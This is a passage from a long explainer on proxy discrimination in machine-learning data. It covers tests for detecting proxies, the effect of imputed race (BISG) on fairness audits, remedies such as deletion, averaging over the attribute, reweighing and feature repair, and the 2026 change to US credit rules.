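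The guarantee also assumes that the auditor has found the best possible predictor, which nobody can be sure of in practice. Suppose the auditor of the two-site firm used a linear model, which can't detect the pattern. The model would have a balanced error rate of 0.5, and the auditor would declare the data safe. A decision tree trained on the firm's records could still select 80 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women. As Feldman and colleagues point out, a better classifier makes the test more sensitive, so the auditor should use one at least as flexible as the model the firm plans to train.

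Predicting the attribute from all the features at once doesn't show which ones are responsible. Removing one feature at a time and repeating the test can help identify them, but it can miss proxies that overlap. If two columns both record part-time work, removing either one changes nothing, and both look harmless. Removing related features as a group, such as everything to do with working hours, is more informative, as is testing how well each group predicts the attribute on its own.

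### Single values that reveal a group

The tests so far average over everyone in the data, so they can give a low score to a feature that reveals a great deal about a few people. *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, a November 2026 paper by Nirek Sharma, proposes a test for this. It divides a feature into regions and finds the one with the highest share of group members. For a category such as occupation, each value is a region. For a number such as income, Sharma sorts people by the feature and divides them into ten equal regions. The test flags the feature if the highest share reaches a threshold T:

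maximum of P(Z = 1 | region) ≥ T

where Z is 1 for members of the group.

A fixed threshold, such as 95 percent, would require much stronger evidence for small groups than for large ones. If a group makes up half the data, the odds of membership in a region where 95 percent of people are members are 19 times the odds in the whole dataset. For a group that makes up 3 percent of the data, the factor would be 614, and for one that makes up 80 percent, it would be 4.75. Sharma instead fixes the factor and lets the threshold vary with group size.

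The derivation starts from Bayes' rule in terms of odds. If π is the group's share of the whole dataset, the odds that a random person belongs to it are π / (1 − π). Learning that the person is in a certain region multiplies those odds by the Bayes factor B, which is how many times more common the region is among members than among non-members. A region with exactly this strength of evidence has a share of members T, where

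T / (1 − T) = B × π / (1 − π)

Solving for T gives

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

If B is 19 and the group makes up 20 percent of the data, T = 3.8 / (0.8 + 3.8) = 0.826. The test then flags a feature if group members make up at least 82.6 percent of some region.

Sharma compared this test with older measures on artificial data for 10,000 people, 20 percent of whom belong to a group. In one feature, the share of members rises steadily from low values to high ones. In another, the "local pocket", members are concentrated in one of the ten regions, near the middle. A third is a yes-or-no feature that is true of only 1 percent of people, most of them members. The table shows the results with the strength of association set to 40.

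| Feature | Highest share of members | Cramér's V | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual rise | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Local pocket | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Rare value | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Correlation misses the pocket almost completely, because group members are no more likely than others to have high values. The AUC of 0.52 is a less fair comparison, because for numerical features Sharma calculated it by ranking people by the feature's raw value, whereas the joint test described above would train a classifier. At this strength, the pocket should contain about 45 percent of all group members and 1 percent of everyone else, so a classifier that learned to rank people in the pocket first would have an AUC of about 0.72. Cramér's V, at 0.57, would also exceed a warning cutoff of 0.5.

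The new test's clearest advantage is therefore with rare values, which score low on all the older measures. Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the audit. A value that applies to 1 percent of people can't cause a large average gap between groups, but a model could still treat those people very differently because of it.

In the Adult data, Sharma tested each sex and race against the other features with B set to 19. The table gives some of the results.

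| Value | Group | People with this value | Share in the group | Threshold | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship: husband | Men | 19,716 | Over 99.9% | 97.5% | Yes |
| Relationship: wife | Women | 2,331 | 99.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Occupation: private household service | Women | 242 | 94.2% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Marital status: married to a civilian | Men | 22,379 | 88.9% | 97.5% | No |
| Native country: Philippines | Asian or Pacific Islander | 295 | 94.6% | 37.9% | Yes |
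| Native country: Japan | Asian or Pacific Islander | 92 | 57.6% | 37.9% | Yes |
| Native country: Dominican Republic | Other race | 103 | 20.4% | 13.7% | Yes |
| Native country: United States | White | 43,832 | 87.8% | 99.1% | No |

The flags for "husband" and "wife", which together cover about 45 percent of the people in Adult, confirm that the test works. The flag for domestic workers is more useful, because an auditor who read only the column names could easily miss it.

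Weerts and colleagues had earlier used mutual information to identify relationship as a proxy for sex, and native country as a proxy for race. A feature's score doesn't show which of its values are responsible, and scoring the values separately can be misleading. Being from the United States has a mutual information of 0.035 with being Asian or a Pacific Islander, compared with 0.019 for being from the Philippines, although only 1 percent of the people from the United States belong to that group. The score for the United States is higher because that value applies to far more people and slightly lowers the chance that each of them belongs to the group.

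The row for the Dominican Republic shows a weakness of the new test. About 80 percent of people from there are not in the "other race" group, but the test flags the value because that group makes up only 0.8 percent of the data. A high Bayes factor means strong evidence, but it doesn't mean that the value can be used to tell who belongs to a group.

The result also depends heavily on B, which the mathematics doesn't determine. In a second dataset, on incomes in California, Sharma set B to 3 and flagged education as a proxy for "some other race", a census category. That group made up at least 29 percent of people without a high-school diploma, by a cautious estimate, just above the threshold of 28 percent. With B at 19, the threshold would have been 72 percent. Sharma suggests that lenders could choose B based on features they already consider acceptable, such as credit scores. That would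 make the test consistent with current practice, but it couldn't show whether that practice was fair.

The size of the regions matters too. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 people in the artificial data share a narrow range of incomes, and all 100 are group members. If they fell in a region with 900 other people, group members would make up only about 27 percent of that region. Smaller regions would reveal the concentration but would also produce more false alarms.

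False alarms accumulate quickly because the test uses the group's highest share in any region of a feature, and an auditor repeats it for many features. For example, a dataset might have 200 people and 40 features, all unrelated to a group that makes up 20 percent of the people. If each feature has ten regions of 20 people and B is 3, the threshold is 43 percent, so nine group members in one region would trigger a flag. The chance of that is about 1 percent per region and almost 10 percent per feature, so the auditor should expect around four false flags. Sharma recommends flagging a feature only if the lower end of a confidence interval reaches the threshold. This would prevent most of the false flags but would also make real concentrations of the group harder to find in small datasets.

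Like the older single-feature measures, the test can miss features that reveal a group only when combined. At the two-site firm, women make up exactly half of each site and half of each shift, so the test would flag neither column.

Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an online lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has patent applications pending on some of the methods, which include a way to adjust flagged features instead of removing them. The formula for T is simple enough for anyone to check, but a lender has an interest in where the cutoff for flagging features is set.

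### When nobody recorded the attribute

All of these tests require the protected attribute, and companies often don't have it. US lenders, for example, generally may not ask about race except for mortgages. Auditors then often estimate the attribute. The best-known method for race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with their address. The literature often calls the result "proxy race", but an auditor creates it to check a model, whereas a proxy is an input to the model.

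BISG starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each racial group, usually from US census tables. It then adjusts this according to where the person lives:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / total

where P(area | race) is the share of all members of that racial group who live in the area, and the total is the sum of the same product over every group. In the earlier segregated town, 80 percent of Black households and 11.25 percent of white households lived in one district. Suppose 30 percent of the town's households with a certain surname are Black and the rest are white. For such a household in that district, the probability of being Black is

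(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1125) = 0.75

For a household with the same surname elsewhere in the town, it is only 0.09. A related method, BIFSG, also uses first names.

The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, point out that this is often untrue, for instance because relatives with the same surname live near one another. They tested how such errors affect an audit, using the records of 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where voters report their own race. They assigned each voter the most probable race under BIFSG, then linked each voter to the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code.

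The imputed race was right for 81 percent of voters, but the program labelled 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters as white, almost a third. It also labelled 82,036 white voters as Black, and they made up 22 percent of everyone it labelled Black.

Based on self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' on average. Based on imputed race, the gap was $3.42, so an audit using imputed race would have overstated the difference by 29 percent.

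This may seem surprising, because mixing up the groups should make them look more alike. To isolate that effect, Xin and colleagues gave every voter the average premium for their reported race, then compared the imputed groups. People labelled Black averaged only $2.08 more than voters who reported being white, because many of them were white. People labelled white averaged $0.37 more, because some of them were Black or belonged to other groups with higher premiums. This reduced the gap between Black and white voters to $1.71.

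The gap looked larger than it was because the errors depended on where people lived. The program tended to assign people to groups that were overrepresented in their area. A white voter in a mostly Black area was more likely to be labelled Black, and a Black voter in a mostly white area was more likely to be labelled white. Premiums were higher in areas with more Black voters, so both kinds of error inflated the racial gap by mixing in differences between neighbourhoods.

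Imputed race still produced a larger gap than reported race, $2.27 compared with $1.74, after controlling for age, sex and the income, poverty and unemployment of each ZIP code. For Hispanic voters, the gap without controls was slightly smaller with imputed race, at $3.32 instead of $3.55, so no simple correction works for everyone. Xin and colleagues cite earlier mortgage studies in which imputed race exaggerated disparities, and lending research in which it understated them. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, likewise warn that an estimate weakly linked to the real attribute can bias an audit in either direction.

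The distortion in the North Carolina example is probably larger than it would be in many audits. Its premiums vary only with ZIP code, age and sex, so errors linked to address have an unusually strong effect. Still, insurance prices depend on location, as do many of the outcomes regulators want to check.

Imputed attributes can make a feature look like a stronger proxy than it is. If an auditor uses BISG to test whether ZIP codes reveal race, they will appear to do so partly because BISG estimates race from addresses. For features unrelated to the errors in the estimates, Sharma shows how to lower the threshold for identifying a proxy. Suppose an estimate gives every member of a group a probability of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1. A region where 95 percent of people are members would then have an average of 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, so the auditor should lower a threshold of 0.95 to 0.86.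 This correction doesn't work for ZIP codes tested with BISG, because BISG's errors are related to where people live.

Even if a lender treats the imputed groups equally, it may not treat the real ones equally. Suppose it receives applications from 100 Black and 100 white people, and its estimate of race is wrong for 30 of the Black applicants and 10 of the white ones:

| Imputed race | Black applicants approved | White applicants approved | Approval rate |
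|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 32 of 70 | 8 of 10 | 50% |
| White | 10 of 30 | 50 of 90 | 50% |
| Everyone | 42 of 100 | 58 of 100 | 50% |

The lender's own audit would find no gap, although the lender approved 58 percent of white applicants and 42 percent of Black applicants. The audit compares imputed groups, and a lender can approve the same share of each imputed group while approving white and Black applicants within it at different rates.

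The same problem affects attempts to correct a model. When the real attribute is unavailable, a common shortcut is to estimate it and then adjust each person's prediction according to their estimated group. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) reports that this generally fails to make predictions fair for the real groups. In the paper's illustration, it leaves the uncorrected model's gap in place. The paper proposes a competing method, but that also needs to learn from data how the features relate to the real attribute.

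It is usually better to obtain the real attribute, even for only some people. A company can ask a sample of people for it, or a trusted third party can hold the information and run the comparison without revealing anyone's answers, much as the national statistics office helped the Dutch student grants agency.

### An order for the audit

The procedure below combines the tests above with advice from Morse et al. and Ceccon et al. It assumes the auditor has the training data but the model has not yet been trained.

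1. Define the decision, the people it will affect and the protected attributes to check, including combinations such as race and sex together. List every feature that the model will receive. Test data from the population in which the company will use the model, because a feature can reveal race in one city and not in another.

2. Obtain the protected attribute, preferably from people's own answers, and store it separately from the model's inputs. If only an imputed attribute is available, measure its errors on a sample whose real attribute is known, and don't use it to test the names or addresses behind it.

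3. Examine the labels before the features. Find out who or what produced them, compare the groups' outcomes, and check a random sample against outside evidence. Proxies can pass on a penalty only if the labels contain one. Ceccon and colleagues recommend considering several possible labels and choosing the one least likely to be biased.

4. Choose the thresholds and the smallest acceptable number of people in a region before looking at any results. Otherwise it is too easy to pick a line that clears a favourite feature.

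5. Test each feature alone. Use correlation or Cramér's V for its overall link to the attribute, and the highest share of group members for individual values. Allow for the number of tests, and check any flagged feature on data that played no part in flagging it.

6. Predict the attribute from all the features together, using both a simple model and a flexible one, and score them on people they haven't seen. Then shuffle the attribute at random among the people and repeat the test, to see what score chance alone produces. If the real score is much higher but no single feature stood out, the proxy is probably a combination.

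7. Find the source by removing groups of related features and by testing each group alone. Ask someone who knows the subject why the link exists and whether the decision has a legitimate need for the information.

8. Record the results with the dataset. Ceccon and colleagues propose a Data Bias Profile with three numbers: the difference between the groups' shares of the data, the Separation Difference for label bias, and sAUC for proxies. The profile has no cutoffs, so it can't certify a dataset as safe. Repeat the audit when the data, the features or the purpose of the model changes, and test the trained model separately for proxy use.

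## Does removing the protected attribute or its proxies remove the bias?

Removing the protected attribute or its proxies usually doesn't remove the bias. Deleting the protected attribute stops a model from using it directly, but the implicit bias in the other columns remains. Deleting the proxies as well can remove more of the bias, but it also removes any useful information in those columns. Other remedies keep the proxies and change either the training data or the way the model makes its predictions. Which of these works depends mainly on whether the bias is in the labels or the features.

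### Deleting the protected attribute

Unawareness, or removing the protected attribute, barely reduces a model's accuracy but often leaves most of its bias in place. Mervič (2023), in *Why Removing Features Isn't Enough*, trained one logistic regression on the Adult census data with the protected attribute and another without it. The two models had very similar accuracy, and the gap between groups in favourable predictions was nearly the same. A third logistic regression predicted sex from the other columns with high accuracy, as expected when those columns include the values "husband" and "wife".

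Leaving out the protected attribute can remove some of the bias, but how much depends on the proxies. In the earlier part-time example, where the assessors took 5 points off every woman's score, leaving it out removed 73 percent of the penalty with one proxy but only 12 percent with twenty.

Removing the protected attribute also makes the remaining bias harder to find. Mervič had to add the attribute back after making the predictions to compare the groups. Xiang points out in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* that most methods of correcting bias need the attribute or a proxy for it. A company that never collects it therefore can't use most of the other remedies.

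Leaving out the protected attribute can even widen a gap between groups. In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) describes a lender that uses college attendance as a sign of ability, because able people earn more and default less. Ability is equally common in all racial groups, but colleges have discriminated against minority applicants, so attendance is a poorer measure of their ability.

Suppose there are 100 white and 100 minority borrowers, and half of each group are able. Able borrowers default 2 percent of the time, and the others default 10 percent of the time. Among white borrowers, 40 of the able ones and 10 of the others went to college. Among minority borrowers, discrimination halved those numbers to 20 and 5.

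| College | White borrowers | Minority borrowers | True risk, white | True risk, minority | Race-blind prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50 | 25 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| No | 50 | 75 | 8.4% | 6.8% | 7.4% |

Both groups have a true average risk of 6 percent. The race-blind model predicts 5.5 percent for white borrowers and 6.5 percent for minority borrowers, because it treats everyone without a degree alike. A model that receives race can learn that minority borrowers without a degree are lower risk than white borrowers without one, since more of them are able people whom colleges turned away, so it predicts 6 percent for both groups.

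The labels in this example are accurate and the feature is biased, which is the reverse of the part-time example. Gillis argues that it is hard to tell in advance whether including race will narrow or widen the gap, so she doesn't conclude that lenders should always include it. If race itself helped to predict default, including it would probably widen the gap.

### Deleting the proxies

Deleting a proxy works perfectly when the column contains no other useful information. Without the part-time column, the regression in the earlier example would predict 67.5 for everyone, and the gap would disappear. Part-time work had no effect on job performance, so the firm would lose no useful information by deleting the column.

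Real datasets are seldom so simple. If the firm had twenty such features and deleted ten, the remaining ten would still carry 79 percent of the penalty, down from 88 percent with all twenty. Similarly, Ceccon and colleagues could still predict sex fairly easily in the Adult dataset after removing the six features most correlated with it.

Gillis tested proxy deletion on records of mortgage applications in Boston. She simulated the defaults by modelling which applications lenders had denied and adjusting the results to match published default rates. She then trained a random forest on 2,000 applicants, using more than 40 variables but not race, and used it to predict the default risk of another 2,000. The median predicted risk was higher for minority applicants than for white applicants. When she also deleted the ten variables most correlated with race, this difference shrank but didn't disappear.

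Part of the improvement was a side effect of using fewer variables. This makes a model worse at telling people apart, whatever their race, so all its predictions move closer to the average. If every prediction moved halfway to the average, the gap between groups would halve, but a lender that accepted the safer half of applicants would still accept the same people.

Another limitation is that Gillis derived the simulated defaults from lenders' denials, so they may reflect the lenders' prejudices as well as real differences in risk. The result is good evidence that a disparity can remain after the ten most obvious proxies are deleted, but it can't show how large the disparity would be for actual repayments.

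A stricter approach is to allow only approved variables. Gillis tried this with a small set of traditional ones, such as income, debt-to-income ratio and loan terms, and the predictions became less accurate. She also discusses a test by Bartlett and colleagues that splits each variable into a part that predicts the outcome and a remainder. A variable fails and is excluded if the remainder correlates with a protected attribute. She doubts that even the traditional credit variables would pass.

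Such restrictions may hurt some of the people they are meant to protect. In 2010, about 11 percent of American adults had no credit record, and another 8.3 percent had one too thin or too old to score. A lender limited to credit scores can't assess these people, but one that also considers rent payments may find that many are good risks. Gillis would rather have regulators apply a lender's pricing rule to a set of test borrowers and examine the resulting prices.

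### Training with the attribute and then averaging over it

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose nearly the opposite of unawareness. The model receives the protected attribute during training, so that it can separate the attribute's effect from the effects of other features. When it makes a prediction, it ignores the person's own attribute and averages over the possible values. For sex, the prediction for someone with features x is

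ŷ(x) = P(woman) × f(x, woman) + P(man) × f(x, man)

where f is the trained model, and P(woman) and P(man) are the shares of women and men in the whole population.

In the part-time example, a regression trained on both gender and part-time status learns the assessors' rule. It gives part-time work a coefficient of zero and takes 5 points off for being a woman. Half the employees are women, so the average penalty is 2.5 points. Applying that average to everyone gives each employee a prediction of 67.5. This removes the gap between men and women, and would do so even with twenty proxies.

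An unaware model produces the same kind of average with different weights. For someone who has worked part-time, it uses the share of women among part-time workers, 86 percent, while Pope and Sydnor use 50 percent. A proxy can pass on a penalty only by changing these weights from person to person, so using the same weights for everyone prevents this without deleting any variables.

This matters most for features that are useful but also reveal the protected attribute. Suppose another firm's assessors gave each employee 60 points, added 10 for high sales and subtracted 5 if the employee was a woman. Of the firm's 100 men, 60 had high sales, compared with 40 of its 100 women. A regression on sales alone predicts 68 for high sales and 57 for low sales. It overstates the value of high sales by a point because low sales partly indicate that an employee is a woman. Averaging over sex gives 67.5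 and 57.5, which restores the correct difference of 10 points. Men's average prediction is still 2 points higher than women's, entirely because more men had high sales.

Pope and Sydnor say their method can eliminate proxy effects while preserving more accuracy than a ban on the contentious variables. Prince and Schwarcz's possible responses to proxy discrimination include a similar idea, requiring firms to use models that isolate the predictive power of non-suspect variables. For models that predict which jobseekers will remain unemployed, IZA World of Labor (2021) mentions the related option of using attributes such as gender, age and ethnicity in only one stage.

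In 2022, Lindholm and colleagues developed the same kind of average for insurance and called the result a discrimination-free price. Suppose women's car insurance claims average €400 a year and men's average €600, and part-time work has no effect on driving. With the same numbers of part-time workers as before, an insurer that sets premiums using part-time work but not sex would charge people who have worked part-time about €429 and everyone else about €538. Averaging over sex gives everyone a premium of €500. In more complicated cases, the averaged premiums may not add up to the expected claims, so the insurer has to adjust them.

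### When averaging fails

The method assumes the model can assign the whole penalty to the protected attribute. It fails when past decision-makers penalised the proxy itself. If the assessors had ignored sex and taken 5 points off everyone who had worked part-time, the regression would give part-time work a coefficient of −5 and sex a coefficient of zero. Averaging over sex would still leave women's predictions 2.5 points lower on average. The assessors might have chosen that rule because they wanted fewer women, but the data would look the same if part-time workers really did worse work.

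Averaging over sex removes only part of the bias when the penalty falls on only some women. If the assessors took 5 points off only for women who had worked part-time, women's average score would be 3 points lower than men's. A model that captured this pattern and averaged over sex would predict 67.5 for part-time workers and 70 for everyone else, so women's average prediction would still be 1.25 points lower than men's. The gap remains because averaging spreads the penalty over all part-time workers, most of whom are women.

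Averaging over race also does not correct biased features. In the college example, it would leave a gap of 1 percentage point in predicted risk, about the same as ignoring race. The lender needs each borrower's race to interpret the college column correctly, and this method prevents the lender from using it.

The training data must also include enough people who don't fit the usual pattern. If every woman and no man had worked part-time, the regression couldn't separate a penalty on women from a penalty on part-time work.

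The method can sometimes help with a stand-in label. In the earlier health-cost example, the system spent $1,000 per unit of illness on white patients and $800 on Black patients. A model given both race and illness would learn those two rates, and with equal numbers of patients, averaging them would give $900 per unit for everyone. Black patients averaged 6 units of illness and white patients 5, so their average scores would be $5,400 and $4,500, correctly showing that Black patients were sicker. But this works only if the records measure illness equally well in both groups, and people with less access to care tend to have fewer recorded diagnoses.

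### Giving records different weights

Some remedies change the training data instead of the model. Reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders described in 2012, gives each record a weight so that sex and outcome are unrelated in the weighted data:

weight = P(sex) × P(outcome) / P(sex and outcome)

For the first firm in the earlier hiring example, the weights are:

| Records | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
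|---|---|---|---|
| Men hired | 60 | 0.75 | 45 |
| Men rejected | 40 | 1.375 | 55 |
| Women hired | 30 | 1.5 | 45 |
| Women rejected | 70 | 0.786 | 55 |

The weighted hiring rate is 45 percent for both sexes. It is also 45 percent for people with and without a career break, so the 18-point gap in the shortened table disappears too. Reweighing removes the implicit bias here because breaks were linked to hiring only through sex.

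At the second firm, which ignored sex and preferred applicants without a break, the same method works only partly. The weighted hiring rates for men and women are equal, but the rate is still about 51 percent for applicants without a break and 39 percent for those with one. A model trained on the weighted data, without sex as an input, would therefore still give men an average prediction about 7 points higher than women's, compared with about 11 points without the weights.

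If a feature fully determines the outcome, reweighing may have no effect. In the earlier example of a legally required licence, the firm hired every licence holder and nobody else. The data contain no exceptions to this rule, so a model would learn it whatever the weights.

In Mervič's comparison on the Adult data, reweighing brought the groups' rates of favourable predictions much closer together and reduced accuracy slightly. It narrowed the gap far more than deleting the protected attribute did.

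Nápoles and his collaborators try to correct explicit and implicit bias in a single step. Their algorithm, as Güven and colleagues describe it, searches for the records most responsible for biased patterns and gives them less weight in training. In preliminary simulations, it reduced implicit bias by up to 76 percent, with little loss of information.

The hiring record roughly shows how weights could weaken a proxy, though the real algorithm is more complicated. Of the 200 applicants, 160 fit the usual pattern of men without a career break and women with one. Giving each of them a quarter of the normal weight would leave the equivalent of 20 people in every combination of sex and career break. Breaks would then no longer predict sex in the weighted data, but the 200 records would have a total weight of only 80. The explicit gap between men and women would also remain, so the algorithm has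 to address both kinds of bias.

The 76 percent figure should be read with some caution. The group's earlier measures of implicit bias used correlations between features and ignored the labels. If the figure comes from a similar measure, it shows that features were less correlated with the protected attribute in the weighted data, not that a model treated people more equally. The weights also don't change the real applicants the firm later uses the model on, among whom women would still be more likely than men to have taken a break.

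### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried both deletion and reweighting on Smart Check, a model meant to identify welfare applications that needed a closer look. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* described the project in 2025. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It kept 15 features, including applicants' assets and whether they had received benefits before.

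In the city's own tests, the model still wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The developers then reweighted the training data, and the difference largely disappeared in further tests. But when the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and women more often than men. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city abandoned it.

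This is strong evidence that leaving out protected attributes and obvious proxies isn't enough, because the city left out both and still found a bias. The evidence on reweighting is weaker. A short pilot includes few wrongly flagged people, so chance could explain some of the reversal. The city also calculated its weights from past investigations, and new applicants may differ from the people it investigated before. Weights that balance errors by migration background don't necessarily balance them by sex.

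### Changing the features

Feldman and colleagues' method, which they call repair, changes the values in each column until men and women have the same distribution, while preserving people's rank within their own group. For example, a man with more work experience than 90 percent of men might have 20 years, while a woman with the same rank among women has 16. The repair gives both the same value in between, such as 18. A company can move the values only part of the way, which preserves more of the original information.

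Repair is appropriate when the feature itself is biased. If an interviewer marks down every applicant from a poor family by 5 points, and poor and rich applicants are equally able, then applicants with the same rank in their own group deserve the same rating, which repair gives them. But if men in the data really do have more useful experience, repair hides a difference that matters for the job. Repair also requires knowing each person's protected attribute when the model is in use, not just during training.

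Repair treats each column separately, so it can miss combinations of columns that together predict the protected attribute. At the earlier firm with two sites and two shifts, it would change nothing, because neither site nor shift predicts sex on its own.

In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma proposes a method that uses the protected attribute only during training. A simple version of the idea is to cap a feature's values. A long credit history can reveal that someone is old, but if a lender recorded every history over, say, 15 years as 15 years, the column would reveal less about age and still help to predict repayment.

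Sharma's feature adjuster generalizes this by adding a correction to each person's value:

adjusted feature = original feature + g(other features)

A program chooses g to reduce the highest share of group members in any region of the feature, while penalizing large corrections. A smaller penalty allows larger corrections, which remove more of the feature's proxy capacity.

In the Folktables data from California, Sharma tested the adjuster on education, the feature flagged earlier as a proxy for "some other race". The model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, and deleting education lowered its AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. The table shows how much of that difference other versions kept when the adjuster was a neural network.

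| Version of education | Highest share of group members in a region | Share of the AUC difference kept |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29% | 100% |
| Small correction | 24% | 89% |
| Medium correction | 16% | 77% |
| Large correction | 14% | 51% |
| Random noise added | 26% | 11% |
| Deleted | 11% | 0% |

The adjuster did much better than random noise, which destroyed most of education's predictive value while barely reducing how well it worked as a proxy. But deleting education lowered AUC by less than 0.01, and the adjuster avoided only a fraction of that loss.

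A more basic problem is that a flexible enough model could learn the correction, subtract it and recover the original education column, because the correction depends only on other features that the model receives. Together, the features therefore reveal group membership exactly as well as before. The adjuster makes one column pass a test that examines columns separately, and Sharma acknowledges that several features can still reveal a group jointly. The results concern proxy capacity and accuracy, so they can't show whether the model's predictions became more equal.

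Datta and colleagues remove proxy use from a trained model instead of changing its data. Their program finds the steps that use a proxy and repairs them, so features that the model doesn't misuse can stay as they are. This approach has the same limitations as their method for finding proxies.

### Does correction sacrifice accuracy?

These remedies often lower a model's accuracy as measured against the recorded labels, which is a common objection to all of them. But a model that reproduces biased labels perfectly is wrong about the people who were labeled unfairly.

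The firm that rewarded high sales and penalised women illustrates the difference. Suppose employees deserve 70 points for high sales and 60 for low sales, regardless of sex. The table gives each model's mean squared error against the scores the assessors recorded and against the scores employees deserved.

| Model | Gap between men and women | Error against recorded scores | Error against deserved scores |
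|---|---|---|---|
| Uses sales and sex | 7.0 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Uses sales only | 2.2 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Uses sales, averages over sex | 2.0 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Uses neither | 0 | 36.25 | 31.25 |

If the firm tested the models on its own records, it would choose the one that uses sex, since that model reproduces the assessors' scores perfectly. That model is also the most biased, with nearly twice as much error against the deserved scores as the two models that use sales. Averaging over sex gives slightly more error than ignoring sex when measured against the recorded scores, but slightly less against the deserved ones. The error that remains after averaging is the same 2.5 points for everybody, so it wouldn't affect who gets promoted.

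Deleting sales removes the gap, but it makes the predictions much worse by either standard. In this example, men deserved scores 2 points higher on average, so a gap of zero isn't the fairest result. The objection therefore applies to proxy deletion but not to averaging, at least when the deleted column contains real information about merit.

The objection is stronger when the labels are accurate. The Adult and Folktables labels record people's actual incomes rather than someone's judgment of those people, so the lower accuracy that Mervič and Sharma report is probably a real loss. If a lender has reliable repayment records but uses a less accurate model, it will refuse more people who would have repaid and lend to more who won't. Gillis warns that vulnerable borrowers may suffer most, because lenders tend to avoid people whose risk they can't estimate. Accepting some loss of accuracy may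 still be right, but the reason would then be fairness rather than correcting errors in the data.

A firm can find out which situation it is in by testing the corrected model on better labels for a sample of people, such as a fresh assessment of employees' work by reviewers who don't know their sex. If the corrected model is less accurate than the original on the old labels but more accurate on the new ones, some of the lost accuracy came from reproducing the old assessors' prejudice.

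## How do lenders and the law treat proxies?

Whether a proxy is legal in the US depends on why someone used it under some statutes and on what effect it had under others. The same model can therefore be lawful for car loans but open to challenge for mortgages. In the EU, legality also depends on how closely the proxy is tied to the protected attribute. Lenders mostly check their inputs one at a time, which catches obvious proxies but misses inputs that act as a proxy only in combination.

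### Two kinds of bias and two kinds of discrimination

US law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected attribute) from disparate impact (a neutral practice that harms one group without sufficient justification). The rough EU counterparts are direct and indirect discrimination.

It is tempting to match explicit bias with disparate treatment and implicit bias with disparate impact. They often do go together, but explicit and implicit bias describe where a pattern is in a dataset, while the legal terms describe what somebody did. Variations on the earlier hiring examples show how they can come apart:

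| What happened | Bias in the data | Likely category in US law |
|---|---|---|
| Managers turned women down because of their sex | Explicit | Disparate treatment |
| A manager rejected people with career breaks in order to hire fewer women | Implicit | Disparate treatment |
| A firm rejected people with career breaks because it distrusted gaps in a CV | Implicit | Disparate impact, unless the firm can justify it |
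| A firm hired everyone with a legally required licence, which more men held | A gap in the sex column | Probably neither |
| A firm deleted the sex column from the first record and trained a model on the rest | Implicit | Disparate impact |

The last row matters most for machine learning. The old decisions were disparate treatment, but whoever trains the model may not intend to harm women and may not know that the model does. According to Weerts and colleagues, most scholars assume that a US developer avoids disparate treatment by leaving out protected attributes, unless somebody deliberately chose other variables to disadvantage a group. Inherited bias therefore falls mainly under disparate-impact law, where that law applies.

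### The 2026 rule on credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds. Regulation B contains the detailed rules, and for almost 50 years it included an "effects test" for disparate impact. Under this test, a neutral practice with a disproportionate effect could break the law unless it met a legitimate business need and no less harmful practice could reasonably meet that need as well.

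The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, removed the effects test in a rule that was published on 22 April 2026 and took effect on 21 July. Under the rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), neutral criteria are now illegal only if they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected attribute.

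Suppose a lender trains a model on old approvals that reflect prejudice, and the model learns to give lower scores to applicants from mostly Black postcodes. Under the old rule, a rejected applicant could point to this effect, and the lender would have to justify it. The new rule requires the applicant to show that somebody chose or used postcodes in order to disadvantage Black people, which will usually be impossible if the training program set the weight on postcodes automatically.

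The law is less clear about a lender that discovers the proxy later and keeps using it. Some commenters asked the bureau to confirm that statistics alone can't prove disparate treatment, but the bureau left such questions of evidence to the courts. In the 1979 case about job preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court required more than awareness that the policy would disadvantage women. If courts read the new rule the same way, knowing about a proxy would not be enough for liability, though it could be evidence of intent.

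The wording also covers attempts to help a group. A lender might favour applicants whose parents didn't attend college because it wants to approve more Black borrowers. On a plain reading, that is a proxy applied with the intention of advantaging people by race. The rule also stops for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes, which serve people who would otherwise be refused.

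The bureau also changed its official comments on credit scoring. It deleted a warning that neutral factors in a scoring system could be challenged under the effects test, but kept the statement that scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively" and so avoid disparate treatment. A formula does give identical scores to people with identical inputs, but so did the regression in the part-time example, which still passed on 27 percent of the penalty on women.

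### The argument over what the Act allows

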